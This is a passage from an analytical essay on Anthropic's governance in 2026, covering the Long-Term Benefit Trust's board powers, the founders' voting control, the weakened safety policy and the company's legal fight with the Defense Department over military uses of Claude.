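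In late October, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*). The trust elected Narasimhan and apparently Liddell too. If the committee wanted to hold the model back and management refused, its two members would need two more votes on a full board, which the other trust-elected directors could supply.

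The same four directors could dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but the founders could keep him on the board and elect allies to the other two seats. His sister Daniela, the company's president, is also a director and sits on the committee that handles nominations and corporate governance. At a company listed on Nasdaq, that committee would normally consist of independent directors, but Anthropic is exempt from the rule because the trust controls most of the board. The trust, a safeguard against management, has thus made it easier for a senior manager to help choose directors, though presumably not the four whom the trust elects.

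### Can the founders and employees overrule the trust?

The 2023 design allowed a large majority of shareholders to override the trust. Fortune (2026) still described this power as a kill switch for investors in June 2026, but the company's charter contained no such power in October. loops found that converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent, and inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the separate agreement that governs it. Anthropic hadn't published that agreement.

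Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The claim is plausible, but it rests mainly on his reading. The filing's opening pages are consistent with it, because they create a class of share that lets employees vote on a few subjects but gives them no profits. Popular AI describes those subjects as "specified protections", and the trust's existence would be an obvious thing to protect. But neither description proves the claim or shows whether overruling the trust means abolishing it, replacing trustees or reversing one decision.

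If Mowshowitz is right, the change protects the trust from Wall Street but leaves it vulnerable to the people it is supposed to watch. Suppose the trust's directors dismissed Amodei over a dangerous release, and the employees sided with him, as OpenAI's did with Altman. Instead of threatening to resign, they might be able to join the founders and vote the trust down. Trustees who expected this might never try to dismiss a popular chief executive.

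The employees' vote could also protect the trust, because the founders would have to persuade the staff before they could remove the trustees. Few employees anywhere have this kind of formal power over their company's governance, and it doesn't depend on how hard the employees are to replace. How they would use it probably depends on how much their shares are worth to them and how much they know about the dispute.

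Somebody should be able to overrule the trust, but an independent court or a public authority could do that without being subject to the trust's oversight. Employees are at least better informed than most outsiders, since they see more of what management does.

### Reasons for the design

Anthropic's lawyers wanted an arrangement that would commit the company to safety while letting investors make money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Later, in September 2026, the company asked its shareholders to approve voting control for its seven co-founders (The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*). This was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic calls the founders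 "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

This argument for entrusting a company to a small committed group depends on the founders staying committed. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which is some evidence that money isn't their main concern. But each owns about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. A delay that cut the company's value by 1 per cent would cost each founder about $200 million, or $40 million if we count only the fifth they plan to keep. They may also simply want to build the most capable model. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with Anthropic expecting to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

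The trust is meant to be the check on all this and to outlast the founders, and its share has no expiry date. After the founders' share lapses, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This slows a hostile takeover, which matters to a company that has long worried about AI falling into the wrong hands, but it also slows ordinary shareholders who want to replace a bad director.

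### Trustees without testers

Critics doubt that the trust is the right body for the job. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. In late October 2026 it had four members and an empty seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs a global health charity. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist at Harvard. Anthropic says trustees should have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of the four made a career in AI safety.

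The trust had such a member until 2024, when Paul Christiano, one of its first five trustees, left to work for the US government. He is now on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

The trustees have some relevant experience. Bernanke ran the Federal Reserve, which presidents would like to control and mostly can't. Stubbs can presumably read a technical report and notice what is missing. But a trustee who spends a few days a month on Anthropic can't rerun its tests, so the trustees will depend on management's briefings unless they have their own testers. They could also elect directors who know AI safety well, but the directors they have chosen so far come mostly from business and government.

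Outsiders also can't easily judge the rules that bind the trustees. According to loops, by 7 October the company had published neither the trust agreement nor a second agreement that might limit whom the trust can elect, though loops expected that the listing might lead the company to publish them. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could either preserve the mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

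Secret rules do more harm here than at an ordinary company, because the trust is supposed to act for people outside it. If the public can't tell what the trustees are allowed to do, it can't criticise them for failing to do it.

### The trust in use

The trust has been slow to use its main power, electing directors. It did not fill a majority of the board's seats until 14 April 2026, when it elected Narasimhan. Jay Kreps, another director it had elected, resigned in May, and by 7 October the trust had not replaced him, although it needed nobody else's consent.

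The empty seat left the board with three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom shareholders had elected. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So if the board had split evenly over a dangerous release during those months, Amodei would have decided. The trust had held a majority for little more than a month before losing it. It also lacked a majority when the company asked shareholders to approve the founders' special share.

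Maybe the trustees saw no hurry because the board agreed on everything important, or maybe they were looking for an unusually good candidate. Either way, if they had expected a serious dispute with management, they would surely have filled the seat sooner.

On 24 February 2026, before the trust had its majority, Anthropic also weakened its safety policy by dropping a promise to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. An anonymous blog post called *the trust* argues that the old limit had given the company a reason to misreport how close it was to the limit. The argument has some merit, since the company both set the limit and measured it. But the board was supposed to consult the trust about changes to the policy, so the trustees either accepted the change or objected and lost. Mowshowitz adds that, in the filing, Anthropic treats slowing down at the frontier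 as something the whole industry must do together.

The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview may be a better example of the trust at work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations because it was unusually good at hacking. The trust reportedly contributed to this decision, but we can't tell whether it made a difference without knowing whether management wanted a wider release and what the trustees did to prevent it. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be careful, since a wave of break-ins using its model would have badly hurt its business. The trust gained its majority only in the middle of that month, so it probably relied on persuasion at least as much as on votes.

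### The dispute with the Defense Department

Like OpenAI, Anthropic answers to public authorities, and in 2026 one of them, the US Defense Department, wanted it to be less restrictive. The department had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million and wanted to be free to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

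On 24 February, the day Anthropic weakened its safety policy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until the evening of 27 February to agree. Hegseth threatened to declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain, or to use a law that can compel companies to produce things for national defence. Amodei refused. When the deadline passed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night.

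The department put the designation into effect in early March under two supply-chain laws, which exist mainly to keep hostile suppliers, such as companies linked to foreign governments, out of military systems. Anthropic stood to lose much more than one contract, because companies that work for the military might also have to stop using Claude in that work.

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, one for each law. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that on 27 August Anthropic won a summary judgment (a decision without a trial) that the designation was unlawful retaliation. The judgment didn't require the department to buy anything from Anthropic or accept its terms. A month later,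 Amodei and other AI executives met Trump at the White House.

The department had a serious argument. Americans elect a government to decide how to defend them. If a supplier like Anthropic, whose founders nobody elected, can forbid lawful uses of a tool the military depends on, it gains a say in military policy without being accountable to voters. Austin's objection to leaving important choices to a few unelected executives applies here too, although Austin wants public control in order to restrain AI companies.

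Anthropic replied that its models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law hadn't caught up with what AI can do with data the government can legally buy. Both claims can be true even if the department is right about who should decide. Congress could settle the question by passing a law on either use. Until it does, a company that gives way to the department is deferring to one part of the executive branch, which isn't the same as deferring to the voters.

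### When public bodies want opposite things

Public bodies asked Anthropic for different things in 2026, although people who want to add "the public" as a principal usually expect it to ask for more caution. California wanted AI developers to keep the safety promises they had published, while the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to give up restrictions it had published. Anthropic refused, and a federal court stopped the department from punishing it for doing so.

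By the test used for Fannie Mae, Anthropic's lawsuit successfully played public authorities against each other. Its managers asked one authority to restrain another, which then lost a power it was already using. Fannie Mae's managers mostly failed when they tried something similar. But Anthropic acted openly, in a court whose job is to hear such complaints, and it was defending limits on dangerous uses rather than hiding false accounts. A company can be harder to steer because it resists an order that would make people less safe, and in those cases we might be glad that it can turn to more than one public authority.

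If a single federal official had instead held all the public's power over Anthropic, that official could have asked the company to drop the restrictions and made every other approval depend on it. No separate agency could have objected, though a court still might have.

The same danger applies to the power that Anthropic proposed in June, which would let the federal government block a model that fails its tests. Threatening to cancel the $200 million contract put little pressure on Anthropic, because the contract was worth about 0.6 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Threatening to block a major new model would put much more pressure on it. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, and a delay that cost it a tenth of that would be more than eight times as expensive as losing the contract. An administration that wanted Claude for surveillance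 could find a fault in a new model during safety testing and offer to overlook it in return.

Public seats on the board would create a similar problem with fewer legal protections. Anthropic won in August because the department had used a specific legal power for a purpose the law didn't allow. A public director could vote to drop a restriction without using any such power, and a judge would find it much harder to tell which votes were retaliation. The outcome would depend on who appoints the directors. A president who wanted fewer limits on military AI could appoint people who agreed, and a later president could replace them with others who wanted to stop all releases.

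None of this protects Anthropic's restrictions from its own management. The founders now have enough votes to ignore shareholders who would rather give in to the government than lose business. But the founders could also give in themselves, and the trust's directors would have to outvote them to prevent it. The restrictions also don't bind other companies. The department turned to OpenAI within hours. OpenAI said its agreement contained similar limits, but the department was no longer negotiating with the company that had first insisted on them.

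A safety regulator could still have the power to block releases without becoming another source of pressure to loosen safeguards. The law would have to list the dangers that justify a block, such as help with biological weapons, and require the regulator to publish its test results and reasons. It would also have to separate the regulator's decisions from government purchasing, so that the officials who buy Claude for the military have no say in whether it passes. Developers would need a quick way to appeal blocks, and someone acting for the public would need the same for approvals of models that failed the tests. Even with these rules, the president, who commands the armed forces, could probably fire the regulator's heads.
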